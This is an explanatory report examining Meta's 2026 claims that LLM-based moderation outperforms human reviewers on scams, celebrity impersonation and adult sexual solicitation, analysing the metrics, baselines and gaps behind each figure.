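# Meta's claims that AI moderation beats human reviewers on scams, fake accounts and sexual solicitation

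## What did Meta claim in March 2026, and what are the claims about?

Meta Platforms, which owns Facebook and Instagram, removes posts, ads and accounts that violate its published rules. Its Community Standards cover posts and accounts, and its Advertising Standards cover ads. For years Meta has used both software and human reviewers to look for violations. Most of the reviewers work for outside contractors. Meta (2022) reported over 15,000 reviewers at more than 20 sites around the world.

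On 19 March 2026 Meta announced that new AI systems would take on more moderation work "over the next few years" and that it would rely less on contractors as they did. Meta (2026) said that in early tests the systems stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught, and cut user reports about the most impersonated celebrities by over 80%. It said they also caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation (content in which adults offer or seek sex) as reviewers did, with fewer mistakes. Bloomberg's *Meta to reduce role of outside content moderators in favour of AI* (2026) added that the systems run on large language models (LLMs), general AI models that can apply a written rule to a post. Engadget's *Meta will move away from human content moderators* noted that Meta did not say how many contractors it would drop.

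Meta wrote that it would deploy the systems across its apps "once we've seen them consistently perform better" than its current methods. Bloomberg quoted "consistently perform better" without the "once", which made a condition for deployment read like a result Meta had already achieved. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), a companion page published the same day, sets a stricter condition, under which "AI-first enforcement" begins only when the technology has beaten the existing systems in all of Meta's tests. Some systems had evidently met it, because Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), also published on 19 March, said the company was beginning to deploy them.

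### How enforcement works

When someone posts, software checks the item against the Community Standards, largely using classifiers, which are older and narrower machine-learning systems that each score content for one kind of violation. If the score is high enough, the software removes the item without involving a person. If the score is inconclusive, the software sends the item to a reviewer. According to Meta's *How technology detects violations* (2023), most removals are automatic, and for most kinds of violation the software finds more than 90% of the content Meta acts on before anyone reports it.

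Users report some of the rest, but a report does not always reach a person. Meta (2024) explained that when its software can analyse the reported item, the software acts on the report or leaves the item up without human review.

The remaining items go into queues. Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* (2022) describes how software routes each item to reviewers with the right language and subject knowledge. The software then ranks items higher if they could do more harm, are spreading faster, or are more likely to break a rule.

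A reviewer then works through the queue post by post. Some decisions are quick, such as a nude photograph that the software missed. Others depend on who is talking to whom. The same word can be a slur from one person and a term of pride from another, and Meta says in *How review teams work* (2024) that it may give reviewers extra context for such posts. Reviewers can also pass hard cases to specialists. Every decision becomes training data for the software, so the existing automation depends partly on years of human judgements.

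Finally, people can appeal a decision unless there are extreme safety concerns, and Meta restores anything it finds it wrongly removed. Meta publishes figures on appeals and restorations in its *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, which has come out twice a year since 2026.

Meta first used LLMs in this process to take posts out of reviewers' queues when it was highly confident that the posts broke no rule, according to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). The March 2026 plan goes much further and gives the new systems work that reviewers had been doing. Meta's examples were repetitive reviews of graphic content and areas where offenders keep changing their tactics, such as drug sales and scams. Later in the year, heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that LLMs had already replaced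 half of all requests for human review.

The order of these steps affects how to read a comparison with "review teams". Reviewers judge what software or users send them. If no classifier flags a fraudulent message and no user reports it, it probably never reaches a reviewer. A system that scans every message can therefore catch scams that reviewers never saw, even if it is no better than a person at telling a scam from an honest message.

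### Four measures

Claims about moderation mix up several quantities. To separate them, suppose a site has 1,000 posts, of which 100 are scams. Its software removes 80 posts, of which 60 are scams and 20 are harmless.

- **Precision** is the share of removals that were correct: 60 out of 80, or 75%. The 20 harmless posts are wrongful removals, which Meta calls over-enforcement mistakes.
- **Recall** is the share of all existing violations that the site caught: 60 out of 100, or 60%.
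- **Proactive rate** is the share of the content acted on that the site found before a user reported it. If users had reported only 8 of the 80 removed posts first, the rate is 72 out of 80, or 90%.
- **Prevalence** is the share of views that fell on violating content. If people viewed posts on the site 200,000 times in all, and 1,000 of those views were of scams, prevalence is 0.5%. Views of a scam count even if the site removed it later.

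The site in the example could truthfully advertise a proactive rate of 90% while 40 of its 100 scams stayed up. Meta acknowledged this limitation of its own figures in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021), writing that its proactive rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing" and calling prevalence the most important metric. Yet the headline scam figure in its March 2026 integrity report is a proactive rate. Meta removed over 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them, but that percentage doesn't measure how many scam ads it never found.

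Meta estimates prevalence by sampling views and having people label the content, a method that Meta's *Measuring Prevalence of Violating Content on Facebook* (2019) compares to testing the air for a pollutant. A post with a million views is a million times more likely to enter the sample than a post with one. Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes a similar method for estimating precision, using a sample of content that Meta has already acted on. The latest precision values in Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) are around 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram, so roughly one action in eleven or twelve was a mistake. The report has no figure for recall.

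Precision and recall usually trade off, because a system that avoids mistakes by removing only the clearest violations will miss others. It can catch more by removing posts and accounts more readily, but more of those removals will be wrong. A claim that a system catches more violations therefore means little without its mistake rate.

### The figures

The table follows the wording of Meta's announcement.

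| Claim | What Meta counted | Baseline | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 scam attempts a day found and mitigated | Attempts to trick people into giving away their login details | Existing review teams, which had caught none of these attempts | The total number of such attempts; what the teams caught and the AI missed; false alarms |
| User reports of the most impersonated celebrities down by over 80% | Reports from users, not accounts | Not stated; presumably reports before the system came in | How many celebrities; over what period; how many accounts Meta removed, and how many wrongly; any result for reviewers |
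| Two times more violating adult sexual solicitation content caught, with a mistake rate more than 60% lower | Violating content caught, and the rate of mistakes | Meta's review teams | The raw numbers; the size and origin of the sample; what counted as a mistake |
| Views of ads with scams and other serious violations down by 7% | Views of ads | Not stated; presumably views without the system | The share of the fall that came from scams; the number of views; where and for how long the test ran |
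| Coverage of languages spoken by 98% of people online | People whose language the systems cover | "Around 80 languages" | The number of languages; accuracy in each |

Only the solicitation claim directly compares a rate for the AI with a rate for human reviewers. It is also the only claim that covers both sides of the trade-off, with more violations caught and fewer mistakes, although what Meta meant by a "mistake" needs to be examined separately.

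The figure of 5,000 scam attempts counts only those that the AI caught and review teams had not. Meta published no count of attempts that reviewers caught and the AI missed, so nobody can say which caught more. The impersonation figure measures users' behaviour, and the 7% figure measures their exposure to ads. Both may reflect real improvements, but neither measures how human reviewers would have done on the same material.

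Meta's two pages also differ slightly. Meta claims "two times more" solicitation content in the announcement and "over two times more" on the companion page. In the announcement, it limits the 80% fall to reports of "the most impersonated celebrities", but on the companion page it applies the figure to "high-profile impersonation", a wider group. The 7% appears only in the announcement. For the impersonation result, the narrower wording is safer to quote.

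Alongside the figures, Meta gave two examples. In the first, the AI stopped an account from being taken over after someone logged in from a new location, changed the password and edited the profile. Each of these changes looks harmless to a reviewer who sees it on its own, but the AI identified the combination as a threat. In the second, the AI detected a website posing as a well-known sporting goods store. The site used the store's real logo, but its prices were unusually low and its web address imitated the real one. Meta attributed the 7% fall in ad views to the system behind this second example, after testing it more broadly.

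The examples help explain why such a system might do well, since weighing several weak signals at once across millions of accounts is tedious for a person. But Meta gave no rates with them. Many honest people travel, change a password and update their profile in the same week, and Meta did not report how many of them the system stopped.

The language claim gives the new coverage as a share of people and the old coverage as a number of languages. The old number probably describes the human workforce, because Meta reports on an overview page that it has over 15,000 reviewers working in more than 80 languages. A few dozen large languages account for a great many of the people online, so the earlier coverage may already have reached most of them. The gain is likely to be in smaller languages, but Meta hasn't published enough to work out its size. Covering a language also doesn't mean judging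 posts in it well.

Days after the announcement, the co-chairs of the Oversight Board, the body that reviews Meta's content decisions, misstated Meta's claim about languages in a published response. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues wrote that the systems work in "98% of the languages spoken by people online". That would be much harder than what Meta claimed, since most of the world's languages have few speakers. The co-chairs also urged Meta to publish its test results.

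### How the claims grew in the retelling

Press summaries similarly overstated the other claims. San Jose Inside's *Meta Reveals Plan to Replace Human Moderators With AI* begins with the claim that Meta's technology outperforms review teams at "detecting fake accounts", although it later reproduces Meta's narrower wording almost in full. Impersonation accounts, which pretend to be a particular real person or brand, are only one kind of fake account. Meta's figure concerned the most impersonated celebrities, and Meta gave no score for human reviewers to compare it with.

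SC Media's *Meta says Meta AI outperforms humans in content moderation and security tasks* broadened the result to moderation as a whole. The article also conflated the enforcement systems with the Meta AI support assistant, a chatbot that Meta launched in the same post to help with things like password resets. And it said human teams "could not achieve" the detection of the 5,000 scam attempts. Meta had said only that no existing team had caught them, which would also be true if nobody had ever sent them to a team.

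Meta's "two times more" figure applied only to violating adult sexual solicitation content. It is the easiest of the claims to inflate, because a summary that omits the category implies that the AI catches twice as many violations overall, which Meta did not report. Meta's later averages are much more modest. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes a November 2026 company statement that the systems found 10% more violations than humans and made 13% fewer mistakes on average.

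### The forerunners of 2025

By March 2026, Meta had been making versions of the claim for almost a year. In its integrity report of 29 May 2025, it said it had begun testing LLMs by training them on its Community Standards. Early tests suggested that LLMs could outperform existing machine-learning models or improve them. After further testing, Meta was "beginning to see" LLMs outperform humans "for select policy areas", but it did not name the areas or give any figures.

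That sentence reached a wider public through NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*. NPR had obtained internal documents about Meta's plan to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments, the checks that new product features go through before launch. The 90% refers to those checks, though it is easy to mistake for a figure about content moderation.

Meta first tied the claim to a specific task on 11 December 2025. Its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) describes one test in which the latest LLMs outperformed both the company's automation and its human review at detecting celebrity impersonation, a common scam tactic. Meta again gave no figure. The report already included the core of the March plan, which was to move to the new models over the next few years and reduce human review wherever LLMs could cover the work.

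In March 2026, Meta added figures and an explicit cut in the use of contractors to a policy it had already announced. Its December claim about impersonation had compared the AI with human review but gave no figure. In March, Meta reported how far user reports had fallen, without comparing the AI with human review. Meta has not said whether the two statements refer to the same test.

### What people would still decide

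Under Meta's plan, people would keep a role in moderation. Experts on its staff would still write the rules, and would design, train and evaluate the AI systems. Meta said it compares each system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers before deployment, and keeps checking accuracy afterwards. It did not publish the accuracy benchmarks a system must meet.

Meta said people would also keep making "the most complex, high-impact decisions", such as those on appeals of disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement. In the announcement, it said people would play "a key role" in these decisions. It went further on the companion page, saying that people would make the final decision on these appeals and inform law enforcement when the law requires it.

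Both are examples of severe enforcement. Much more often, Meta takes down a single post and leaves the account alone. Users can still appeal such a removal under the new arrangement, but Meta did not promise on either page that a person would decide the appeal.

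## What does catching twice as much sexual solicitation with 60% fewer mistakes mean?

Facebook had no separate rule against sexual solicitation between adults until October 2018. Before then, its sexual exploitation policy also covered solicitation, and reviewers complained that it did not distinguish the two. A company spokesperson quoted in Out (2018) gave posting an ex's intimate photos to shame her as an example of exploitation, and inviting swingers to a named bar on Friday at eight as an example of solicitation.

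Meta's current rule, *Adult Sexual Solicitation and Sexually Explicit Language*, bans offering or asking for sex, whether or not money is involved. It covers escort services, erotic massages, sex chats and sharing nude pictures, and giving contact details for any of them. It also bans offering or asking for pornography. Meta says it has the rule because such deals may involve trafficking or coercion. People may still discuss the subject to condemn it, educate or report news, and they may campaign for sex workers' rights. Meta shows some other material, such as links to adult subscription sites, only to adults.

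Meta's rule on sexual solicitation also covers graphic descriptions of genitals, arousal or sex, which aren't solicitation. Its March 2026 figure is for "violating adult sexual solicitation content", and Meta did not say whether that included graphic language. This could matter because software can find explicit words much more easily than a veiled offer.

The hard part is identifying veiled offers. A slang term for prostitution violates the rule when the post also signals availability, a price, a place or a way to get in touch. Another version on Meta's policy site defines indirect solicitation as sharing contact information, or suggesting direct contact, together with a "sexually suggestive element", which can be slang, a commonly sexualised emoji, a pose or a fetish scenario. The same text allows people to express a desire for sex, so a post about being lonely tonight is allowed unless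 it includes a phone number.

Both wordings combine things that are harmless on their own, which makes violations hard to identify. A woman who poses in lingerie and writes "message me for bookings" may be selling sex, or she may be a model looking for work. A reviewer who applied the suggestive-element wording mechanically would remove the post in either case, while one who looked for an actual offer of sex would have to guess her intention.

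### The Oversight Board's criticism

The Oversight Board's *Gender identity and nudity* (2023) centres on reviewers' trouble with indirect offers. It rules on two Instagram posts that Meta had removed as solicitation. A transgender and non-binary couple in the United States had posted photos of one or both of them bare-chested, with their nipples covered, and asked for donations towards chest surgery. Reviewers cleared the first post after three user reports, but another reviewer removed it after a fourth. Meta's software flagged the second post three times, and reviewers cleared it twice before removing it. The couple appealed both decisions and lost. Meta called the removals errors only after the Board took up the cases, and it could not explain why its reviewers had seen solicitation.

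The Board found a likely cause in Meta's internal guidance, which was much broader than the public rule. Meta instructed reviewers to treat a link to a social media profile, or to a subscription site such as Patreon, as an implicit "offer or ask", and to treat breasts covered by hands or objects as a sexually suggestive pose. A fundraising link next to a covered chest therefore came close to meeting both conditions, although nobody had offered sex.

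Meta gave the Board another example of the same problem, in which a model poses suggestively and tags the photographer to give credit. The post meets both conditions in the guidance, yet Meta considers it harmless because the model does not intend to solicit sex. Meta acknowledged that some reviewers might wrongly remove such posts through an "overly-technical application" of the guidance.

The Board called the criteria overbroad and said they were bound to catch a lot of content unrelated to solicitation. It cited ACON, an Australian HIV education group that had begun choosing its words to avoid removals, and Joanna Williams, a researcher who had interviewed twelve sexual health organisations, nine of which reported harm from Meta's moderation in this area. Both had written in to the Board, so their comments are better evidence of the kind of mistake Meta makes than of how often it makes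 it.

The Board recommended that Meta explain the two conditions publicly, with examples, and rewrite the guidance to require a clearer connection between the offer and the suggestive element. Meta agreed to both in part in its reply, *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Post Containing A Photo*. It promised to align the guidance with the public rule and to work on clearer definitions, but it would not list examples, partly because it did not want to make the rule easy to get around.

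This dispute affects how to read any score for solicitation. If an AI system removed the model's photo, a scorer who follows the old guidance literally would count the removal as a violation caught, while a scorer who asks whether anyone was soliciting sex would count it as a mistake. Meta did not define "mistake" when it published its figure, or say which version of the rule the test used.

### What Meta compared

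"Two times more" ordinarily means twice as much, and that is the safer reading, although taken literally, two times more than 100 is 300. Meta added "over" on its companion page, which makes the figure a minimum but doesn't show how far above it the result was.

Meta compared the AI with "our review teams" in the announcement but with "people" on the companion page, which leaves some doubt about who these humans were. Beating the contractors who work through the queues would be a smaller achievement than beating the experienced reviewers Meta checks each system against before deployment. The solicitation result came from early-stage testing, and Meta did not say which group took part.

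Meta left its older software out of the comparison. This gap is significant because a company deciding what to deploy needs to know how the new system compares with the older classifiers and human reviewers working together.

### A worked example

Meta published no counts, so this example uses invented numbers that fit its two claims. Reviewers remove 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly. The AI catches twice as many real violations, and the share of its removals that are wrong is 60% lower.

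| Invented figures | Reviewers | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Violations correctly removed | 900 | 1,800 |
| Harmless posts wrongly removed | 100 | 75 |
| All removals | 1,000 | 1,875 |
| Share of removals that were wrong | 10% | 4% |

The reviewers' 10% is invented too, but it is not far from the 9% or so that Meta reports for all removals on Facebook.

In this example, the rate of mistakes falls by 60%, but the number of mistakes falls by only a quarter, from 100 to 75, because the AI removes so many more posts. Headlines about "60% fewer mistakes" conflate the two. The drop in the number depends on the reviewers' own error rate. If a share *e* of their removals is wrong, the AI makes 0.8(1 − *e*)/(1 − 0.4*e*) times as many wrongful removals as they do. That expression never exceeds 0.8, so the number of wrongful removals falls by at least a fifth.

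This holds only if the AI catches exactly twice as much. If "two times more" meant three times as much, the AI would correctly remove 2,700 posts. At the same 4% error share, it would also wrongly remove more than 110. That is more than the reviewers did, despite the AI's much lower error rate, because it would remove so many more posts overall.

The table doesn't show how much solicitation stayed up, so Meta's claim could be true whether the AI catches most violations or few. If the site held 2,000 violations, recall rises from 45% with the reviewers to 90% with the AI, and 200 violations remain. If it held 20,000, recall rises from 4.5% to 9%, and 18,200 remain.

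The AI's 1,800 catches also may not include all 900 posts that the reviewers caught. If it missed 300 of them, a company that replaced its reviewers with the AI would stop catching those 300, even though its total doubled. Meta did not report how many posts both caught.

### Why it matters that both measures improved

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a classifier removes only posts that score above a strict threshold. It removes 420 posts, 20 of them wrongly. Its engineers then lower the threshold, and it removes 920 posts, 120 of them wrongly. Correct removals have doubled from 400 to 800, but the share of removals that are wrong has risen from about 5% to 13%. The classifier is no better than before at telling an offer of sex from a harmless post.

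Meta reported progress on both catches and mistakes, which is the best argument for taking its claim seriously. A system that catches twice as many violations in the same set of posts while making a smaller share of mistakes must be better at separating violations from harmless posts.

Human reviewers have a threshold too, though nobody sets it directly. Some remove a post when in doubt and others leave it up, and their guidance influences which they do. The usual way to compare them fairly with an AI is to adjust the AI until it makes mistakes at the same rate as the reviewers, then count what each catches. An AI that already catches more with fewer mistakes would also catch more in that comparison, provided that it and the reviewers judged the same posts.

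### Which rate of mistakes?

So far "rate of mistakes" has meant the share of removals that were wrong. It could also mean the share of harmless posts that the reviewers or the AI removed, and the consequences are then very different.

Suppose reviewers see 10,000 harmless posts and wrongly remove 1% of them, for 100 mistakes. The AI scans a million harmless posts and wrongly removes 0.4%. Its error rate is 60% lower, as Meta claimed, but it makes 4,000 mistakes. If it also caught 1,800 real violations, more than two thirds of everything it removed would be harmless. Even a tiny error rate produces many wrongful removals when nearly all the posts a system scans are harmless.

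If the AI had judged the same 10,000 harmless posts as the reviewers, it would have made 40 mistakes to their 100, a better result than the one in the table. Choosing the wrong one of the two meanings is a serious error only when the AI reviews far more material than people do.

Meta has used both kinds of figure for its own removals. In its report for the third quarter of 2025, it described the same errors as about one in ten removals and as fewer than one in 1,000 pieces of content produced. The second figure is close to the share of harmless posts wrongly removed, since Meta removed less than 1% of all content. In the integrity report it published on the day of the March announcement, Meta wrote that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content, and then that "our rate of mistakes" had stayed consistent.

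The 60% figure for solicitation still more likely refers to the share of removals that were wrong. Three months earlier, Meta had adopted precision as its measure of wrongful removals, and a 60% fall in that share is a gain in precision. On the companion page, Meta also said the result meant "protecting more people from wrongful enforcement", which would be an odd way to describe a system that made 40 times as many mistakes. But Meta has never said which rate it used.

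### What reviewers and the AI got to see

Reviewers judge only what users report or software selects. Someone looking for an offer of sex has little reason to report one, so even blatant offers may never reach a reviewer if the older classifiers miss them too.

As with scams, an AI that scans everything has an advantage even if its judgement is no better than people's, and here that advantage can put it ahead on both of Meta's measures. Suppose that human reviewers and the AI are equally skilled, and that both are wrong in 4% of their removals of blatant-looking posts and 16% of their removals of ambiguous ones. The reviewers have to deal with whatever is in their queue. They remove 500 posts of each kind and make 100 mistakes, 20 on the blatant posts and 80 on the ambiguous ones. The AI scans the whole site and acts only on blatant posts. It removes 1,875 of them and makes 75 mistakes.

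In the table above, the AI catches twice as much in total as the reviewers, with a 60% lower error share. All of its advantage comes from having more easy cases to choose from. If it worked through the reviewers' queue, it would do exactly as well as they did.

Meta's older software already removed more than twice as much content under the sexual solicitation rule as human reviewers did. In the first half of 2025, Meta removed 214,280 pieces of content under that rule on Instagram in the EU, according to its *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Instagram* (2025), and another 645,031 on Facebook (Meta, 2025). Automation accounted for about 605,000 of these removals, which leaves about 255,000 for people, a ratio of about 2.4 to 1. By that measure, Meta could have said that its older systems also caught more than twice as much as people, although the counts include wrongful removals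 and graphic language. On Facebook, automation removed more than three times as much as people did, while on Instagram it removed slightly less. A ratio that varies this much between apps probably depends on how Meta divides up the work as well as on who judges better.

The division of work also affects the reviewers' own error rate, because Meta's LLMs already clear some harmless posts before anyone reviews them. In a hypothetical queue of 1,000 harmless posts, 900 are obviously harmless and 100 are tricky. Reviewers clear all the obvious ones and wrongly remove 20 of the tricky ones, an error rate of 2%. If an LLM clears the 900 obvious posts first, the reviewers make the same 20 mistakes on only 100 posts, so their error rate rises to 20% even though their judgement hasn't changed. If Meta measured mistakes as a share of harmless posts, an AI scored on the original mixture would look far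 better than reviewers scored on the remaining posts.

Time per post also affects accuracy. In its 2023 decision, the Oversight Board criticised Meta's nudity rules for requiring reviewers to apply long lists of exceptions rapidly. A reviewer with ten minutes to look at the linked profile and the account's earlier posts would probably decide more solicitation cases correctly than one who has to move on in seconds. Testing reviewers at their normal speed makes sense if Meta wants to know what it would gain by replacing its current workforce, but it can't show that people are worse than AI at understanding the rule.

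Meta's usual way of testing makes it plausible that the AI and the reviewers were scored on different posts. According to Meta's EU report, before launching a new AI tool, the company runs it on current content and only logs what it would have done. Reviewers then check the tool's accuracy. Separately, Meta audits random samples of its reviewers' decisions. If the solicitation figure came from these two procedures, the AI was scored on posts it had picked out and the reviewers on posts from their queue. Meta hasn't said whether it did this or gave both the same posts.

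### Could the AI simply be better at judging these posts?

If the AI and the reviewers judged the same posts and the AI caught twice as many violations, the reviewers missed at least half, since the AI can't have caught more than all of them. That would be a very poor record for trained people, so a good part of the gap more likely comes from the two sides having judged different posts.

It is still possible, though. Coded offers depend on slang, and Meta has few reviewers for some languages. In the EU report, Meta listed three reviewers each for Estonian and Latvian and one for Maltese, for Facebook and Instagram combined. It also had about 4,600 reviewers worldwide for content such as nudity, where language hardly matters, but they would be less help with a post whose meaning depends on a local word for an escort. An LLM that knows the word could catch offers that a reviewer would miss.

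Removals under this rule also seem to have been unusually unreliable. Of the solicitation removals that people in the EU appealed in the first half of 2025, Meta reversed 40% on Instagram and 58% on Facebook, compared with 16% and 12% for hateful conduct. Meta cautions that some restored posts had been removed correctly and that some mistakes are never reversed. The counts also mix decisions by software with decisions by people. Even so, a system could cut the error rate sharply in a category like this one without being close to perfect.

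Consistency could account for some of the fall in mistakes. The couple in the Oversight Board's case lost their first post because Meta kept sending it to new reviewers until one of them decided to remove it. If each reviewer has a 1% chance of wrongly removing a harmless post, four reviews raise the chance of removal to almost 4%, and ten raise it to nearly 10%. If an AI gives the same answer every time, new reports don't add to the risk, but it repeats any mistake on every similar post. An AI that had learned to treat a tagged photographer as a method of contact would remove models' photos across the whole site, whereas human reviewers would let some of them through.

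Some evidence from a related rule suggests that LLMs find content the older systems missed. Meta credits them with reducing the prevalence of adult nudity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% of views in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% by mid-2026. But the solicitation result was far better than the later averages in heise online, which were 10% more violations found and 13% fewer errors. Either LLMs are unusually good at moderating solicitation, or the early test favoured the AI more than the later ones did.

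## Do the figures show that AI finds fake accounts better than people do?

Meta's definition of a fake account covers more than impersonation. It includes accounts that people create to break Meta's rules, many of them for spam, and personal profiles made for a business or a pet. Scammers also use fake accounts to pose as real people, according to Meta's *Our Policies Against Scams and Fraud*.

Impersonation seems to account for a small share of the fake accounts Meta acts on. TipRanks' *Meta Removes 10 Million Fake Profiles as It Cracks Down on Spam* (2025) cites Meta's statement that it removed about 10 million profiles posing as well-known content creators in the first half of 2025. Over the same six months, Meta acted on roughly 1.7 billion fake accounts on Facebook. Impersonators also copy many people who aren't creators, but even ten times as many profiles would be only about 6% of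 that total.

The drop of over 80% in user reports that Meta announced in March is therefore weak evidence about fake accounts in general. But Meta's regular enforcement figures show that people were doing little of the work of finding them.

### Software already found nearly all of them

In a submission to a UK parliamentary committee, Meta (2026) wrote that it had acted on about 1.1 billion fake accounts on Facebook in the fourth quarter of 2025, and that its automated systems had detected 99.9% of them before any user reported them. Meta added that this proactive rate had stayed above 99% throughout, while quarterly totals ranged from 687 million to 1.4 billion.

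The table also includes Meta's estimates of how many Facebook users are fake. The estimates for early 2025 come from Social Media Today, and those for the second half of the year come from Meta's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* report to the EU.

| Quarter | Fake accounts Meta acted on | Estimated fake share of Facebook users |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | About 1 billion | 3% of monthly users |
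| Q2 2025 | 687 million | 4% of monthly users |
| Q3 2025 | 692 million | 4% of daily users |
| Q4 2025 | 1.1 billion | 5% of daily users |

The first-quarter count is what remains of the 2025 total of 3.5 billion, reported by PPC Land (2026), after subtracting the other three quarters.

Meta acted on 1.1 billion fake accounts that quarter, or about 12 million a day. If all of its roughly 15,000 reviewers had done nothing else, each would have had to judge about 800 fake accounts every day of the quarter, and also check and clear many genuine ones. Users were the first to report only about 1.1 million of the fake accounts, and some of those reports probably never reached a person either, since Meta's software handles many reports by itself.

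Human reviewers are therefore a weak baseline for this job. Meta's software was already finding more fake accounts than its reviewers years ago, before it used LLMs, so a similar result now doesn't show what LLMs add. A more useful test would compare the new systems with the older software on accounts that the older software often gets wrong.

The proactive rate can't replace such a test. It leaves out the accounts that nobody ever finds, and it can be very high even when the software is poor at the hard cases. Suppose a spammer's script creates a million accounts and Meta's software removes them all within minutes, before any user reports one. Meanwhile, 1,000 carefully made fakes operate for months without the software finding any of them. Users report 900, which Meta then removes, and nobody notices the other 100. Meta's proactive rate would be 1,000,000 out of 1,000,900, or 99.9%. If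 users had reported none of the 1,000, the rate would have been 100%.

Meta's estimate of the share of its users who are fake is more informative than the proactive rate, because it includes accounts that have escaped removal. The estimate rose from 3% to 5% during 2025, while the proactive rate stayed above 99%. Part of the rise may come from Meta's switch from counting monthly users to counting daily users. Still, 5% would mean 50 million fake accounts for every billion daily users.

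Even this estimate probably leaves out accounts that nobody is using yet. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes about 575,000 Facebook accounts, mostly created in Pakistan, which Meta believes someone was storing for later use in scams. The accounts did almost nothing, so classifiers that look for suspicious behaviour had almost no activity to analyse. Meta found them partly through their names, which a script had assembled from Hindi letters without regard for the rules of the language. A reviewer who reads Hindi would probably have recognised some of the names as gibberish at once, but users have little reason to report an account that never posts.

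The totals are also hard to interpret. Meta's published counts fell from 4.33 billion fake accounts in 2024 to 3.5 billion in 2025, according to yearly totals that PPC Land took from VAB, a trade body for video advertising. VAB has a commercial interest in making social media look unsafe for advertisers, but it was adding up Meta's own numbers. PPC Land points out that a high count can mean strict enforcement, a large problem or both. A falling count is also ambiguous, because the total leaves out the millions of attempts to create fake accounts that Meta blocks every day. If Meta got better at blocking them, the published number would go down.

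### What a fall in user reports can mean

Meta has described the fall in impersonation reports at least three times, and its wording about the cause has varied. In the March announcement, Meta wrote that stopping more impersonators had "helped" to reduce reports. On the companion page, it wrote that AI "reduced" them. In the August threat report, it wrote that its detection systems had "contributed to" the fall. "Helped" and "contributed to" leave room for other causes, and several are possible.

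The number of reports depends on how many impersonators there are, how many people see each one, and what share of those people report it. These multiply, so a fall of about 42% in each would cut reports by 80%. The number of impersonators might not have fallen at all. If Meta removed each one after one hour instead of five, and people came across it at a steady rate, reports would also fall by 80%. Users would benefit from that too, but Meta would not have found more fake accounts.

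A drop in the share of people who report, by contrast, doesn't protect anyone. It can happen when fakes become more convincing, when people give up on reporting, or when the reporting process changes. Meta said in the March announcement that it would change its methods for reporting violations. Its new support assistant also accepts reports of impersonation accounts, and Meta hasn't explained whether it includes those in the same count. The assistant was only just reaching most users in March, so it probably had little effect on a result from early tests, but it could affect later figures more.

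Meta warns against relying on user reports alone and gives two examples. In the first, a network of more than 500,000 accounts and pages used AI-generated pictures to lure people into gift-card fraud. Many people saw the pictures as ordinary junk and may never have reported them. In the second, a network of about 5,000 Instagram accounts posed as charities and animal rescuers. Donors expect nothing in return, so many never learned of the fraud, and a good impersonation can therefore lead to fewer reports than a clumsy one.

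Reports of other kinds of content also fell. Drecksler (2026), summarising Meta's EU figures, wrote that every major category of user report on Facebook fell by double digits in the first half of 2026, although reports of terrorist content on Instagram rose by almost 38%. Most of that period came after the early tests, and a fall of 10% or 20% would be far short of 80%. Still, the wider fall is a reason to want a comparison group before crediting a drop in reports to one system.

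Meta was also using other tools against the same scams. Meta's *Scams Are Bad for Business* (2025) reported that expanding facial recognition had more than doubled the number of scam ads with celebrities' images that the company could detect and remove in testing, and that user reports of scam ads had fallen by more than half in 15 months. Eight days before the March announcement, Meta's *Fighting Scammers and Protecting People With New Technology and Partnerships* (2026) introduced more AI against celebrity and brand impersonation, which may or may not be the system behind the 80% figure.

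Some of these tools work on ads, while the March claim is about accounts. The ad tools may still have affected the figure, because Meta never said whether "user reports of the most impersonated celebrities" covers only reports of accounts. In August it repeated the figure in a passage about deepfake videos that promote fraudulent investments. If reports of such videos count, facial recognition could have produced part of the fall in reports. Facial recognition is also AI, but its success would not show that an LLM had outperformed the reviewers.

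### Why the choice of celebrities matters

Meta measured the fall in reports among the celebrities whom scammers had impersonated most. Reports about these celebrities would tend to fall even if Meta did nothing, an effect called regression to the mean. A singer might normally attract 1,000 reports a month, then 5,000 in the month when a gang of scammers uses her face. If Meta puts her on the list because of that month, reports will fall by 80% when the gang moves on to someone else. The effect would be smaller if Meta chose the names over a long period, since some people attract impersonators year after year, but Meta gave neither the period nor the number of names.

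Scammers may also have changed whom they impersonate because of Meta's enforcement. In August, Meta reported that as its defences improved, scammers had switched from posing as global celebrities to posing as doctors, soldiers, aid workers and financial advisers, whom victims find harder to check. This shift is some evidence that the defences worked, but it also means reports about celebrities could fall by 80% while total impersonation fell much less, or not at all.

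Some of the new fakes might not count as impersonation. A scammer who invents a doctor, rather than copying a real doctor's profile, impersonates nobody, and no real doctor exists to complain about the account. The victim may be no better off than if the scammer had pretended to be a film star. This is another reason to prefer the narrow wording about celebrities to the companion page's "high-profile impersonation".

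Even with all these alternative explanations, a fall as large as 80% is unlikely without some real improvement. People probably did come across fewer fakes of those celebrities, partly because of Meta's AI. Meta could have estimated the AI's contribution by switching the system on for a random half of the names and comparing the two halves. But even that experiment would only measure the effect of using the AI, not whether it finds fakes better than human reviewers do.

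### The test that did include people

The claim that AI beat people at spotting impersonators rests on one sentence from December 2025, in which Meta wrote that LLMs had "outperformed" both its software and its human review in one test. This comparison is more relevant than the 80% figure, and it includes the older software, which Meta left out of its solicitation claim.

Without numbers, though, "outperformed" could mean several things. The LLMs may have caught more impersonators, made fewer mistakes, or both. They may have beaten the software and the reviewers separately, or the two working together, which would be harder. Meta's claim would be true whether the LLMs had a small lead on 200 accounts or a huge lead on 200,000.

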